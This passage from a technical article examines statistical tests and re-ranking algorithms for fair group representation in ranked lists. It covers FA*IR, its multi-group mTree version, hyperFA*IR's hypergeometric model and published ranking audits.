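With a 50% target, a list of a thousand profiles can pass the test with one woman in the first ten places, but it needs at least 463 women overall. The test therefore allows a shortfall of 40 percentage points in the top ten and less than four over the full list, even though most readers see only the top.

This pattern arises because ten coin tosses are much more likely to come out lopsided than a thousand. But it makes the choice of k important. A platform that mainly cares about its first page of ten results could set k = 10 and test that page more strictly, but the test would then not cover any lower positions.

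### Short lists with low targets

The gaps in the table of corrected levels are a defect of the 2017 method. For lists of forty places, the method produced no level for any listed target of 40% or less.

Because the minimum table contains whole numbers, lowering α_c slightly often changes nothing until a requirement moves down a place and the error rate drops abruptly. For a list of forty places and a 10% target, no value of α_c gives an error rate of 10%. At 0.081, the table requires one protected item by place 24 and a second by place 40, and it rejects 11.9% of fair lists. At 0.080, the second requirement would move to place 41, past the end of the list, so only the first remains and the rate drops to 8.0%.

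Zehlike, Sühr and Castillo (2020), in *A Note on the Significance Adjustment for FA\*IR with Two Protected Groups*, deal with this by searching over tables instead of levels. (The two groups in the title are one protected group and one unprotected.) They define a table's mass as the sum of its entries. Lowering the level never raises an entry, so for a given k and p, two different tables can't have the same mass. The mass can't exceed 1 + 2 + … + k, so the search is finite. The algorithm narrows the range until it reaches neighbouring masses, computes the exact error rate of each table and picks the table whose rate is closest to α.

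The closest rate can be above α. In the forty-place example, 11.9% is slightly closer to 10% than 8.0% is, so the search picks the table that rejects too many fair lists. *hyperFA\*IR* instead takes the largest level at which the error rate doesn't exceed α, which here gives the table with the 8.0% rate. It estimates this level by generating random fair lists and recording the smallest binomial probability F across each list's prefixes. This is often faster than the original search.

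Some masses also have no table. With a 50% target and ten places, the mass drops from 12 to 10 because two requirements have exactly the same probability, 0.0625, and change together. The error rate is 11.1% at mass 12 and 7.5% at mass 10, so a search for 10% ends between the two. The note's stopping rules don't cover this case, so an implementation has to add one that does.

### Several protected groups

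*Fair Top-k Ranking with multiple protected groups* (Zehlike, Sühr and colleagues, 2022) explains why running the test separately for each protected group causes problems when the results are used to re-rank a list. In its example, a lender ranks credit applicants, with a 30% target for each of two protected groups, young white applicants and older black applicants. In score order, the top ten includes one older black applicant in ninth place and one young white applicant in tenth. Correcting the list for young white applicants alone moves one of them up to seventh place and pushes the older black applicant down to tenth.

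Merging the groups into one with a 60% target doesn't solve the problem. In this example, older black applicants have higher scores than young white applicants, so they take the first three protected places, and the first young white applicant comes ninth. The same thing happened with real data from COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to predict reoffending. With two age groups merged, the procedure did nothing for people under 25, who made up 22% of the dataset but none of the top 500 by score.

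The 2022 test replaces the coin with a die that has one side for each group, weighted by the target shares. Its distribution is multinomial. A prefix with x₁ members of group 1, x₂ of group 2 and so on fails if

P(X₁ ≤ x₁ and X₂ ≤ x₂ and …) ≤ α,

where X₁, X₂ and so on are the counts that the die would produce. The unprotected group has a side on the die but no minimum.

With more than one protected group, a prefix can have several acceptable minimum combinations instead of a single minimum number. Suppose two protected groups each have a target of one third, and α is 0.1 without correction. In the first four places, the probability of at most one member of group 1 and none of group 2 is 5/81, or 0.06, so a ranking with one and none fails. Adding a member of either group is enough to pass, because the corresponding probability is 0.14 for two and none and 0.26 for one of each. The acceptable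 minimums at place four are therefore (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2).

The minimum table becomes a tree, which the paper calls an mTree. Each level represents a place in the list, each node gives one acceptable set of minimums, and each path from the root gives one way to keep the list acceptable at every place. A surplus in one group can make up for a shortage in the other, within limits. In this example, no number of members of group 1 can make up for the absence of group 2 from the first six places, because six rolls of the die produce no members of group 2 only 8.8% of the time.

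The tree can grow exponentially with the length of the list, and the researchers found no exact method of correcting for repeated tests. Instead, they build a tree at a trial significance level, test 10,000 simulated lists against it, adjust the level and repeat. Several shortcuts reduce the computation. When the targets are equal, half of the tree mirrors the other half, and a regression on smaller trees gives a good first guess for the level. Even with these shortcuts, a corrected tree for six protected groups and a hundred places takes several weeks to compute. The tree can be reused for any list of up to a hundred places with the same targets, but changing one target requires a new tree.

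The simulated correction is also less precise. In an experiment on 1,500 places of the COMPAS data, with one protected group and a 50% target, the ranking by score passed the exact binomial version of the test but failed the multinomial version. Zehlike and colleagues recommend the binomial version when there is only one protected group.

### What passing and failing mean

A list passes if any shortfall is small enough for chance to explain. At a 50% target, three protected items in the first ten places pass even without a correction. An unfair process can still produce lists that pass. Suppose each place went to a protected item with probability 30%. Over ten places, the uncorrected test with a 50% target would reject only 51% of such lists.

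In this test, a smaller significance level α lowers the minimums and so protects the group less, even though a small α is the cautious choice when announcing a discovery. Zehlike and colleagues also score a list by the largest α at which it still passes. A higher score means that the list stays closer to the target or exceeds it.

The test is one-sided and sets no upper limit on protected items, so a list of only protected items passes at any target. To guard against over-representation, a user has to also test the other group or use a two-sided version, which *hyperFA\*IR* includes.

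A failed test shows that a list is unlikely to have come from coin tosses with probability p, but it can't distinguish bias from other causes. Some lists fail by chance. At a 10% error rate, about five of the 54 XING searches would fail even if every list were fair. The target may also be higher than the group's share of the pool, in which case even a random order will often fail. Or the ranking may measure something that differs between the groups. *hyperFA\*IR* gives the example of a ranking by height, in which women would come lower than men without any discrimination.

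### Distance measures without a pass mark

Yang and Stoyanovich used their generator for a different purpose, which was to study three measures of how far a ranking is from proportional. The simplest, rND, compares the protected group's share in the first 10, 20, 30 and so on places with its share of the whole list:

rND = (1/Z) · Σ |c(i)/i − share in the whole list| / log₂(i), for i = 10, 20, 30, …

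The logarithm gives the first ten places twice the weight of the first hundred. Z is the largest value the sum can take for a list with that many items and protected members, so the result runs from 0 (best) to 1 (worst). A second measure, rKL, replaces the difference in shares with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard way of comparing two probability distributions. It changes more smoothly, so it is easier to optimise, and it works for more than two groups. The third, rRD, compares ratios of protected to unprotected items and is meaningful only when the protected group is a minority.

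These measures can give the opposite result from the prefix test. In the list NNNNNPPPPP NNNNNPPPPP, the first ten and first twenty places are both exactly half protected, so its rND is 0, a perfect score, but the prefix test at a 50% target rejects it by place five. The list PPPPPPPPPP NNNNNNNNNN passes the prefix test but has an rND of 1, the worst possible, because rND counts a surplus as heavily as a shortfall.

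The values are also hard to interpret. On the COMPAS data, with black defendants as the protected group, Yang and Stoyanovich found an rND of 0.23 but an rKL of 0.04 for a ranking by number of prior arrests. Neither measure has a threshold that separates fair from unfair, and the same value can mean different things for different lists. With twenty items, half of them protected, a random order gives an rND of 0.4 or more about 18% of the time, but in a list of several thousand, a value that high would almost never occur by chance.

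## Testing against a finite pool and block by block

In the coin-toss model, every place has the same chance of going to a protected item, regardless of the places above it. That suits a search engine with millions of pages, but not a conference with a few dozen applicants. Complexity Science Hub's *New Approach Fixes Flaw in Fairness Algorithms* gives the example of 50 applicants, 30% of them women, where the first five places all go to men. Now 15 of the remaining 45 applicants are women, so a random draw would pick a woman for the sixth place with probability 33%, but the coin-toss model still uses 30%. *hyperFA\*IR*, which researchers at the same institute developed, replaces the coin tosses with draws from the actual pool.

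### The hypergeometric model

Suppose a pool has n items, of which n_p are protected. If group membership has no influence on the ranking, every order of the pool is equally likely, so a fair list is a random permutation. The number of protected items in the first k places then follows the hypergeometric distribution:

P(y protected items) = (n_p choose y) · (n − n_p choose k − y) / (n choose k)

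The numerator is the number of ways to choose y protected and k − y unprotected items, and the denominator is the number of ways to choose any k items.

In the paper's main example, ten people apply to a conference and three belong to the protected group. The first place goes to a protected applicant with probability 3/10. If the first two places go to one applicant from each group, two protected applicants remain among eight, and the probability for the third place falls to 1/4. If one applicant from each group is left when the organisers reach the ninth place, the probability rises to 1/2.

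These shifts change the result of a test. The first five places include no protected applicant in 8.3% of random orders, compared with 16.8% under the coin-toss model. At an uncorrected significance level of 10%, such a list fails the hypergeometric test at place five but does not fail the binomial test until place seven.

The target is now the group's share of the pool. The XING list for "economist" failed the binomial test at a 40% target. But its first ten places pass when tested against the list's own pool of forty profiles, because the chance of so few women among them is about 15%.

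### How much the size of the pool matters

The binomial and hypergeometric models have the same mean, p·k, but the hypergeometric count varies less. Its variance is the binomial variance multiplied by (n − k)/(n − 1). It is about a tenth smaller than the binomial variance when the list takes a tenth of the pool, and about half as large when the list takes half. When the list takes the whole pool, the variance is zero because the count must equal n_p.

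*hyperFA\*IR* follows the statistics literature in putting the point where the models noticeably diverge at about 10% of the pool. For a pool of 100 with 30 protected items, these are the minimums at an uncorrected level of 10%:

| Prefix | Average count | Binomial minimum | Hypergeometric minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 10 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| First 20 | 6 | 3 | 4 |
| First 50 | 15 | 11 | 12 |
| First 80 | 24 | 19 | 22 |

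The stricter minimums follow from an inequality that Werner Uhlmann proved in 1966. If k is at least one below the expected number of protected items, the probability of drawing k or fewer is no greater in the hypergeometric model than in the binomial. *hyperFA\*IR* wrongly states that the same holds for the probability of drawing exactly k. If half of a pool of 100 is protected, the probability of exactly 24 protected items in the first 50 places is 14.6% in the hypergeometric model and 10.8% in the binomial. The error doesn't affect the test, which uses only the cumulative probabilities.

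The paper also recommends the hypergeometric model for small protected groups, and gives the example of a scholarship with 100 applicants, five of them protected, and 15 places. The models barely differ over 15 places. The chance that a random order puts no protected applicant there is 44% under the hypergeometric model and 46% under the binomial. The gap widens further down, and a list that still has no protected applicant fails the hypergeometric test at place 37 and the binomial test at place 45. The paper recommends the binomial model when the pool is very large or its size is unknown.

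### Fairness at the bottom of the list

A random order is still random when read from the bottom up. In a finite pool, the number of protected items is also fixed, so a shortage in the top k places means an equal surplus in the remaining n − k. A two-sided test, which checks for both shortage and surplus, therefore gives the same result for the top k as for the rest of the list. This matters when lower places still have value, as on a waiting list for housing or university admission.

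The equivalence holds only between the two sides of a single cut. If the top ten places in a list of 100 are fair, so are the bottom ninety, but the last ten places need their own test. Under the coin-toss model, a fair top ten does not even imply a fair bottom ninety. When one group runs out, the other fills every remaining place, and a test of only the upper places will not detect this.

### The Monte Carlo correction and the fairness score

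Testing every prefix again raises the family-wise error rate, so *hyperFA\*IR* looks for a stricter level α_c. It does so by simulation, known as a Monte Carlo method:

1. Generate a large number of random orders of the pool.
2. In each order, and at each place up to k, calculate F, the probability of that many protected items or fewer.
3. Record the smallest F in each order.
4. Sort these smallest values. For α = 10%, the value a tenth of the way up the sorted list is α_c.

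When every prefix of a list of 100 items, 30 of them protected, is tested, α_c is 1.59%. Estimating the distribution of the smallest values to within 0.1 percentage points, with 90% confidence, takes about 1.5 million random orders.

The same simulation gives an observed list a fairness score, which is the share of random orders whose smallest F is as low as the list's or lower. The score is an ordinary p-value for the whole series of tests. A score of 4% means that 4% of random orders look at least as unfair as the observed one.

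The conference example is small enough to work out by hand, because three protected (P) and seven unprotected (N) applicants can form only 120 patterns.

| List | Smallest F | Where it occurs | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| NNNNNNPPPN | 3.3% | None in the first 6 | 4/120 = 3.3% |
| PNNNNNNNPP | 6.7% | One in the first 8 | 10/120 = 8.3% |
| NNNNNPPPNN | 8.3% | None in the first 5 | 15/120 = 12.5% |

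The second list fails at 10% even though a protected applicant comes first, because the other two come last. The third list shows a flaw in the procedure. Its score of 12.5% is a pass, but step 4 sets α_c at 8.3%, and the paper rejects any list with an F at or below α_c. That rule rejects the third list, and it rejects 12.5% of fair lists instead of at most 10%. Using the score instead, or rejecting only lists with an F strictly below α_c, avoids the problem. In larger pools the possible values lie closer together, so the difference shrinks.

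*hyperFA\*IR* uses simulation on the grounds that an exact calculation is infeasible for the hypergeometric model. An exact calculation already existed in genetics. In *Discovering Motifs in Ranked Lists of DNA Sequences*, Eden, Lipson and colleagues (2007) looked for DNA patterns that occur unusually often near the top of a ranked list. Their statistic is the smallest hypergeometric probability over all prefixes. They tested for a surplus at the top, but a shortage of protected items there is a surplus of unprotected ones, so the same calculation works with the labels swapped.

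Their method treats each list as a path across a grid, where each point gives the number of places filled and the number of protected items among them. It first marks every point where F is at or below the observed minimum. It then starts with a probability of 1 at the origin and moves it across the grid one place at a time, setting the probability at each marked point to zero as it goes. From a point with j places filled and y protected items, a share (n_p − y)/(n − j) moves to the point with one more protected item, and the rest moves to the point with one more unprotected item. The exact score is one minus the probability that reaches the end. Wagner (2015), in *The XL-mHG Test For Enrichment*, describes an implementation that takes milliseconds for lists of thousands of items, and adds an option to test only the first L places.

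### University rankings

*hyperFA\*IR* applies the test at the 10% level to students ranked by grade point average at an elite university. A government scholarship had enabled the university to take in more low-income students.

The first cohort had 56 students, 58% of whom had low socioeconomic status. These students were under-represented in most of the ranking, though not at the very top. A one-sided test of all 56 prefixes gave a score of 4.11%, which counts as unfair. The binomial model gave a higher score but also rejected the ranking. In the second cohort, low-status students made up 32% and appeared in proportion throughout. A two-sided test gave scores above 70% in both models.

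Women, the protected group in the third cohort, were over-represented. They all appeared in roughly the first 70% of the ranking, leaving only men in the rest. The ranking scored 1.68% under the hypergeometric model but passed under the binomial model. The men-only bottom of the ranking produced this difference, which is the clearest practical one between the models in the study.

For the first cohort, the researchers chose a one-sided test after seeing which way the ranking leaned. This roughly doubles the chance of a false alarm, because they would have run the opposite test if the ranking had leaned the other way. Doubling the p-value to about 8% corrects for this, and the ranking still fails at the 10% level, but not at the 5% level.

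### Weighted draws for affirmative action

A random order of the pool reproduces the pool's own shares, so the basic model can't express a higher target. The weighted version gives each protected item ω times the chance of an unprotected one at every draw. To make the first place go to a protected item with probability ρ, set

ω = ρ/(1 − ρ) · (1 − p)/p,

where p is the group's share of the pool. With 30 protected items in a pool of 100 and a target of 50%, ω is 2.33. If the first ten places then go to five items from each group, 25 protected and 65 unprotected items remain, and the chance for the eleventh place is 47%. The count now follows what statisticians call Wallenius' noncentral hypergeometric distribution.

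Under the weighted model, the protected group's average share declines gradually, from 50% at the first place to about 43% of the first 50, 36% of the first 80 and 30% of the whole list. A coin with a 50% chance would keep the average share at half until the protected items ran out, typically around place 60, and the last forty or so places would all go to the other group. The weighted model avoids that long run at the end, but it would not satisfy a policy that requires half of a long shortlist to come from the protected group.

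An auditor can also use the formula to estimate ω from an observed ranking. The value that makes the ranking most likely indicates how strongly the process favoured one group.

### Separate tests for each block

The same logic applies to fixed blocks, such as results pages. The figures that follow are original calculations, not published results. They assume a pool so large that earlier blocks don't change the odds in later ones, so the binomial model is adequate.

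With a 30% target and blocks of ten, a fair block has no protected items with probability 0.7¹⁰, or 2.8%, so a block with none fails at the 10% significance level. A block with one passes, since the probability of one or none is 14.9%. Over ten blocks, however, a fair list has a 25% chance of at least one block with no protected items, so the test needs a correction. Šidák's formula is too strict for overlapping prefixes but exact here, because separate blocks share no places. It gives a per-block significance level of 1 − 0.9^(1/10), or about 1.05%.

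An empty block has a probability of 2.8%, which is above the corrected significance level, so it passes. No block can contain fewer protected items, so the corrected test can't reject any list, even one with no protected items in a hundred places.

Now suppose each of the ten blocks has exactly one protected item. Every block passes, even without the correction. But the list as a whole has 10 protected items in 100 places against an average of 30, and the probability of 10 or fewer is about 1.6 in a million. The ordinary prefix test also catches this list, by place 30 at the latest. (The example needs a large pool. If the list ranked a pool of exactly 100 with 30 protected items, one item in each of the first nine blocks would leave 21 for the last ten places.)

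The problem is low power, meaning a low chance of detecting a real shortfall. Suppose a process with a 30% target actually gives each place to a protected item with probability 20%. For a list of 100 places, power depends on how the auditor divides it:

| Division | Corrected level | A block fails with | Fair lists that fail | Lists made at 20% that fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 blocks of 10 | 1.05% | No possible count | 0% | 0% |
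| 5 blocks of 20 | 2.09% | 1 or fewer | 4% | 30% |
| 2 blocks of 50 | 5.13% | 9 or fewer | 8% | 69% |
| 1 block of 100 | 10% | 23 or fewer | 8% | 81% |

Larger blocks make a shortfall easier to detect but harder to locate, and a block of 50 can pass even if the first page has no members of the group. With ten blocks and a 30% target, a block with no group members can fail only if it has at least 13 places. At a 10% target, it needs at least 44.

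Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, found the same limit for yes-or-no decisions and call the region below it the "no-power" zone. If 90% of a population gets a negative decision, a subgroup needs at least 35 members, all with negative decisions, before the difference is significant at 5%. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, advise auditors to work out how much data they need to detect unfairness. A platform can get the extra data by pooling the first pages of many searches into one count. The test then still covers only the top of the list but uses more than ten places.

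The choice of block boundaries can also change the result. In an example from Wagner, five marked items occupy places 1, 3, 4, 6 and 19 of a list of twenty. The probability of at least this many marked items appearing by chance is 3.2% for the first four places, 7.3% for the first five and 1.4% for the first six. At the 5% level, an auditor who tested only the first five places would find no significant result. Testing all the prefixes together, with the exact correction, gives a p-value of 2.4%.

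### Published audits of rankings

Audits of real rankings have mostly used cumulative counts. In *An External Fairness Evaluation of LinkedIn Talent Search*, Behzad, Devic and colleagues (2025) collected search results, which LinkedIn shows recruiters in pages of 25. Women were under-represented on the first page in nearly every search where the researchers could estimate the whole pool. The cumulative gap had almost vanished after about 75 places, and they concluded that essentially no gender skew remained by the third or fourth page.

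Part of that convergence would appear even in random orders. In a pool of 150 with 30% women, a random order would typically miss the pool share by about 8 percentage points in the first 25 places and by less than 3 in the first 100. But random orders would not put the gap on the same side in nearly every search, so the evidence for a skew on the first page still holds. Later pages can also be unbalanced when the cumulative gap vanishes. If the first page is four women short and the count is on target at place 100, the next three pages together have four women more than their share. Separate counts for each page would show this directly.

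*Detection of Groups with Biased Representation in Ranking* (2023) searches for any group whose count in the top k falls outside given bounds for some k in a range, without requiring the groups to be named in advance. With so many groups and prefixes, some groups will fall outside the bounds by chance, and the bounds alone don't distinguish them from the rest.

How much a shortfall matters also depends on how far people read. In *Quantifying the Impact of User Attention on Fair Group Representation in Ranked Lists*, Sapiezynski, Zeng and colleagues (2019) weight each position by the attention it is likely to get and show that the same ranking can appear biased for or against a group depending on the assumed pattern of attention.

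Other audits use more than group counts. *An Outcome Test of Discrimination for Ranked Lists* (2021) uses what happened to the candidates after the ranking. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) presents Condor, which, unlike count-based tests, controls for features relevant to the task when testing whether a ranking depends on group membership.

Sequential audits, which examine evidence as it arrives, would suit a platform that produces new rankings every day. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026) develops one for predictive models, not ranked lists. It tests whether a disparity exceeds a set tolerance rather than whether it is exactly zero. A tolerance would help with very long rankings, where even a trivial difference becomes statistically significant.

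### Evidence of bias and fixed quotas

A statistical test checks whether chance could explain a shortfall of protected items, while a quota requires a set number of them regardless of the cause. With a 30% target, a quota for blocks of ten would require three protected items in each block. The list with one protected item per block misses this quota in all ten blocks but passes every block test.

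A fair coin-toss process can also break a quota. It puts fewer than three protected items in a block of ten 38% of the time, so fewer than 1% of fair lists would meet the quota in all ten blocks. A broken quota is therefore weak evidence of bias. Passing a test is also weak evidence of fairness when the test has low power. An organisation that wants three protected candidates on every page has to require them, because pages with far fewer will pass a significance test.

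*hyperFA\*IR* differs from a quota when it is used to audit a list. But it can also re-rank a list that fails, by moving protected candidates up until every prefix reaches its minimum. Those minimums are then quotas, even though they are lower than proportional ones and come from a probability model. Complexity Science Hub presents the method as an alternative to rigid quotas and suggests that it offers a legitimate way to promote diversity after the US Supreme Court's rulings on university admissions, but gives no legal analysis.

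## The FA*IR re-ranking algorithm

A list that fails the prefix test can be reordered in many ways that pass. Putting every protected candidate at the top is one way, but it moves high-scoring candidates down further than the test requires. FA\*IR looks for the order that passes with the smallest loss to the candidates it moves down.

In their 2017 paper, Zehlike and colleagues define the task as choosing k people from a larger pool and putting them in order. The list has to meet four conditions, in this order of priority:

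1. Within each group, people with higher scores come first.
2. Every prefix passes the test.
3. Selection utility, which concerns the people left off the list, is as high as conditions 1 and 2 allow.
4. Ordering utility, which concerns the people on the list, is as high as the other three allow.

Condition 1 means that FA\*IR relies on the scores to order candidates within a group. That order is still right if the scores understate every woman's ability by the same amount, but if they are too low only for women who took parental leave, FA\*IR will keep those women below the others.

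### Measuring the worst individual loss

Both utilities are based on individual losses. A person's loss is the difference between their score and the lowest score ranked above them, or zero if no one above them has a lower score. Someone left off the list counts as ranked below everyone on it. Selection utility is the negative of the largest loss among people left off the list, and ordering utility is the negative of the largest loss among people on it, so the best possible value of each is zero.

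In the six-item example, the list 10, 9, 8, 6 includes the protected 6 instead of the unprotected 7. The 7 has a loss of one point, and no item on the list has a loss. The list 6, 10, 9, 8 contains the same items, so it has the same selection utility, but its ordering utility is −4 because the 10 is ranked below the 6.

The utilities in the 2022 survey by Zehlike and colleagues add up scores over the whole list, so one person's large loss may barely change the total when the list has a thousand places. A measure based on the worst loss reflects that loss and also shows who bears it.

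The measure is based on differences in score, so it records almost no loss for someone who falls 300 places behind people with nearly the same score. It also reflects only the largest individual loss, so it doesn't show how many other people lose out or by how much.

### Two queues and one decision per place

FA\*IR builds the list from the top down:

1. Sort the protected people into one queue and everyone else into another, both by score.
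2. Compute the minimum table for the target share, the list length and the corrected significance level.
3. At each place, check whether the list would fall below the table's minimum without another protected person. If so, take the first person in the protected queue.
4. If not, compare the first person in each queue and take the one with the higher score. A tie goes to the protected person.

With a 50% target and the uncorrected table, the six-item example runs like this:

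| Place | Minimum | Protected so far | First in each queue (protected, unprotected) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 6, 10 | 10, on score |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 6, 9 | 9, on score |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 6, 8 | 8, on score |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 6, 7 | 6, required by the table |

The result is 10, 9, 8, 6, with a DCG of 22.26, 1.9% below the score order.

A higher target produces both kinds of loss. At 70%, the uncorrected table requires one protected item by place two and another by place four, so FA\*IR returns 10, 6, 9, 5. The 9 ranks below the 6, a loss of three points, and the 8 is left out while the 5 is included, also a loss of three points. DCG falls to 20.44, about 10% below that of the score order.

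Step 3 works with any table of minimums. *hyperFA\*IR* replaces the binomial minimums with hypergeometric ones. Celis, Straszak and Vishnoi had a similar procedure for a single group, but they took the table as given instead of deriving it from a test.

The algorithm is fast because it doesn't sort the whole pool. Each queue needs to hold only the best k people of its group, and for a pool of n people the running time grows as n + k log k, provided k is well below n. A search engine can also compute the table of minimums once and reuse it.

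### Checking the optimality proof

Zehlike and colleagues prove in five steps that no list meeting conditions 1 and 2 does better than FA\*IR's.

1. Each group is in score order, so a loss can only arise between the groups.
2. In the list with the best selection utility, only an unprotected person can have a loss from being left off. If a protected person had missed out to a lower-scoring unprotected one, swapping the two would improve the list without lowering the protected count in any prefix.
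3. Two lists with the same number of protected people contain the same people, because both take the best of each group.
4. FA\*IR's list has the same number of protected people as the best list. If it had more, a higher-scoring unprotected person could have taken the place of the last protected one.
5. FA\*IR's order is also the best, because a list with fewer protected people in any prefix would fail the test.

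The first three steps hold, apart from details about tied scores. Steps 4 and 5 have a gap because they assume that FA\*IR chose every protected person on the list to meet the table's minimum, but it also chooses protected people when they have the higher score. In that case, no higher-scoring unprotected person is available to replace them, and a list with fewer protected people at that point might still pass the test.

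Ties cause another problem for step 4. Suppose the list has one place, the table requires no protected people, and two people, one protected and one not, both score 5. Either choice is optimal, so optimal lists can differ in how many protected people they include.

The conclusion is still correct, and a shorter argument proves it. Suppose FA\*IR ranks an unprotected person, Tom, below a protected person, Ana, who has a lower score. Let Ana be at place i and be the j-th protected person on the list. FA\*IR would have put Tom, or someone in his queue with at least his score, at place i unless the table required a protected person there.

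Any other list that passes the test also has at least j protected people in its first i places. Ana is one of them, because her group is in score order. At most i − j of those places remain for unprotected people, and they go to the i − j with the highest scores. Those people are above Ana in FA\*IR's list, and Tom is not among them. So Tom's loss is unavoidable, because every list that meets conditions 1 and 2 either ranks him below Ana or leaves him out. Protected people have no loss, since FA\*IR never passes over a protected person for someone with a lower score.

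This argument proves more than the original one, because it shows that FA\*IR minimises every person's loss at once, not just the worst-off person's. It therefore doesn't matter here that the measure ignores smaller losses. The argument applies only when there is a single protected group with enough members and losses are measured in points.

### The 2017 experiments

Zehlike and colleagues tested the algorithm on four datasets. They ranked the 1,000 people with the lowest predicted risk of reoffending among about 18,000 in the COMPAS data, as if choosing people for a pardon or a shorter sentence. They also ranked the top 100 of 1,000 people in a German dataset of credit ratings. For the SAT, an American college admissions test, they reconstructed 1.6 million scores from the published distribution and ranked the top 1,500. The fourth dataset was their collection of XING profiles.

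"FA\*IR: A Fair Top-k Ranking Algorithm" compares FA\*IR with a score-repair method that Michael Feldman and co-authors published in 2015. The repair method gives each protected person the score of the unprotected person who holds the same relative position in their own group. If women are the protected group, a woman who outscores 80% of women gets the score of a man who outscores 80% of men. Sorting by the repaired scores then gives each group a share of the top positions roughly equal to its share of the pool.

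In the table, "drop" is the number of places lost by the person on the list with the largest loss in points. Someone else may have lost more places.

| Data and protected group | Share of pool | Target | Share in score order | FA\*IR: share | FA\*IR: NDCG | FA\*IR: drop | Repair: share | Repair: NDCG | Repair: drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, African Americans | 51% | 50% | 25% | 46% | 0.9858 | 319 | 51% | 0.9779 | 393 |
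| COMPAS, women | 19% | 20% | 28% | 28% | 0.9999 | 1 | 19% | 0.9972 | 278 |
| German credit, under 25 | 15% | 20% | 9% | 15% | 0.9983 | 7 | 15% | 0.9952 | 8 |
| German credit, under 35 | 55% | 60% | 24% | 50% | 0.9913 | 30 | 55% | 0.9853 | 36 |
| SAT, women | 53% | 60% | 49% | 57% | 0.9996 | 365 | 56% | 0.9996 | 241 |

FA\*IR falls short of its targets because its test rejects only shortfalls too large to be explained by chance. At a 50% target, the corrected table for 1,000 places requires 463 protected people, which accounts for the 46% in the first row. The 15% for people under 25 is the minimum from the uncorrected table. The 2017 method had no corrected significance level for a 20% target and 100 places, which Zehlike and colleagues fixed in 2020.

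In several rows, the two methods reach different protected shares, although the paper describes them as the same. In the COMPAS test by race, the repair moved more African Americans onto the list than FA\*IR did, which explains part of its larger loss. The results for people under 25 are easier to compare because both methods reached a protected share of 15% and had the same selection utility. In that test, the largest ordering loss was 0.044 for FA\*IR and 0.166 for the repair, with scores running from 0 to 1.

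The repair did better than FA\*IR in the SAT experiment. It had a drop of 241 places, compared with 365 for FA\*IR, and half the selection loss, while the ordering losses were equal. FA\*IR had the harder task, with a target of 60% when women were 53% of the pool. Neither drop was large in points, as the largest ordering loss, 0.0167, is about 40 points on a test scored out of 2,400. The reconstructed scores came in steps of ten points, so many people had the same score and the original order among them was arbitrary.

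The methods also differ in how they treat a group that is already overrepresented. Women held 28% of the COMPAS list in score order, above their 19% of the pool. The repair brought them down to 19%. FA\*IR sets no upper limit on a group's share, so it left the women's overall share unchanged and made only a small correction to the order. The person with the largest loss moved down one place, even though that loss was 0.224, slightly more than the 0.203 of the person who fell 319 places in the test by race.

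For XING, the researchers ranked the profiles by their own crude score instead of the platform's order, so the experiments never re-ranked the lists that open the paper. With targets of 30% or 40%, all three score-ranked lists already passed, and FA\*IR changed nothing.

Zehlike and colleagues conclude that the loss of utility is small, which is true when it is measured by NDCG. In the COMPAS test by race, NDCG fell by only 1.4%, but the largest drop in rank was 319 places. FA\*IR keeps the order within each group, so an unprotected person loses exactly one place for each protected person who overtakes them. The drop in the table doesn't count about 210 other people who fell off the list. In a further test with men as the protected group, NDCG rounded to 1.0000, but the largest drop was 161 places.

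NDCG barely changes with these drops because its discount is nearly flat far down a list. Falling from place 600 to place 919 reduces a person's position weight by only about 6%, and someone with a similar score takes the vacated place. The effect on the person who moved depends on where readers stop. If a parole board considers only the first 700 names, it will not consider someone who falls from 600 to 919.

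### Re-ranking for several groups

With several protected groups, the minimum table becomes a tree, and the algorithm has to choose a path through it. The algorithm of Zehlike and colleagues (2022) keeps one queue per group and takes the branch with the higher probability under the die model, choosing at random if two branches are equally likely.

With two protected groups, a target of one third each and an uncorrected level of 10%, the list needs a person from either protected group by place three, and the algorithm picks the group at random. At place four it can require a second person from that group, which has a probability of 0.14, or one from the other group, which has a probability of 0.26, so it chooses the other group. In the lender example, this puts young white applicants in places 3, 6 and 9 and older black applicants in places 4, 7 and 10.

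The algorithm could instead follow the branch with the highest scores. Zehlike and colleagues reject this because bias can affect protected groups to different degrees. If the scores underrate black women more than white women, choosing by score would keep favouring white women. The algorithm still compares scores across groups when the tree requires no additional protected candidate, because it then takes the highest-scoring candidate from all the queues.

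When the algorithm rejects the highest-scoring branch, the optimality proof no longer applies. A high-scoring member of one protected group can then rank below a low-scoring member of another, even when a different path would have avoided this. The problem statement for several groups therefore requires only "high" selection utility, whereas the 2017 version required the optimum.

Zehlike and colleagues ran the new version on a smaller COMPAS dataset of 6,173 people. In one test, they ranked the top 500 with two protected groups, people aged 25 to 45 and people under 25. Merging the groups had lowered NDCG by only 0.1%, but it brought nobody under 25 into the top 500. The new version brought some in when each group had a separate target equal to its share of the pool. NDCG fell by 3.5%, and the largest drop for an unprotected person was 287 places. With a target of one third for each group,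 NDCG fell by 5.8%, and one person in the protected group aged 25 to 45 dropped 116 places to make room for younger people.

Another test used young women of colour, young white women and young men of colour, the three groups that ranked lowest by score. None of them appeared in the top 300.

| Version and target | Loss of NDCG | Largest-loss unprotected person's drop |
|---|---|---|
| Separate groups, pool shares (2.8%, 1.2% and 13.4%) | 1.8% | 38 |
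| Separate groups, 25% each | 18.1% | 206 |
| One merged group, 75% | 15.4% | 208 |

The 25% target was extreme for young white women because it corresponds to 75 of the 300 places and the dataset contains only about 74 such women, although the test's minimum is lower than the target. Merging the groups lost slightly less ranking utility but divided the benefit unevenly, giving young men of colour about ten times as much exposure (position weight) as young white women. When the groups were kept separate, all three received nearly equal exposure.

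The experiments also show why score order within groups is worth requiring. A competing method, the Continuous Fairness Algorithm, shifts every group's scores towards a common distribution. In the test by age, it left only one person over 45 in the top 500. That person originally ranked 341st by score, while the best-scoring person over 45, originally third, dropped off the list. Zehlike and colleagues suspect that the method handles near-ties badly. FA\*IR always takes the next person in a group's queue, so it can't drop a group's best scorer in favour of a lower-scoring member.

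### Software and groups that run out

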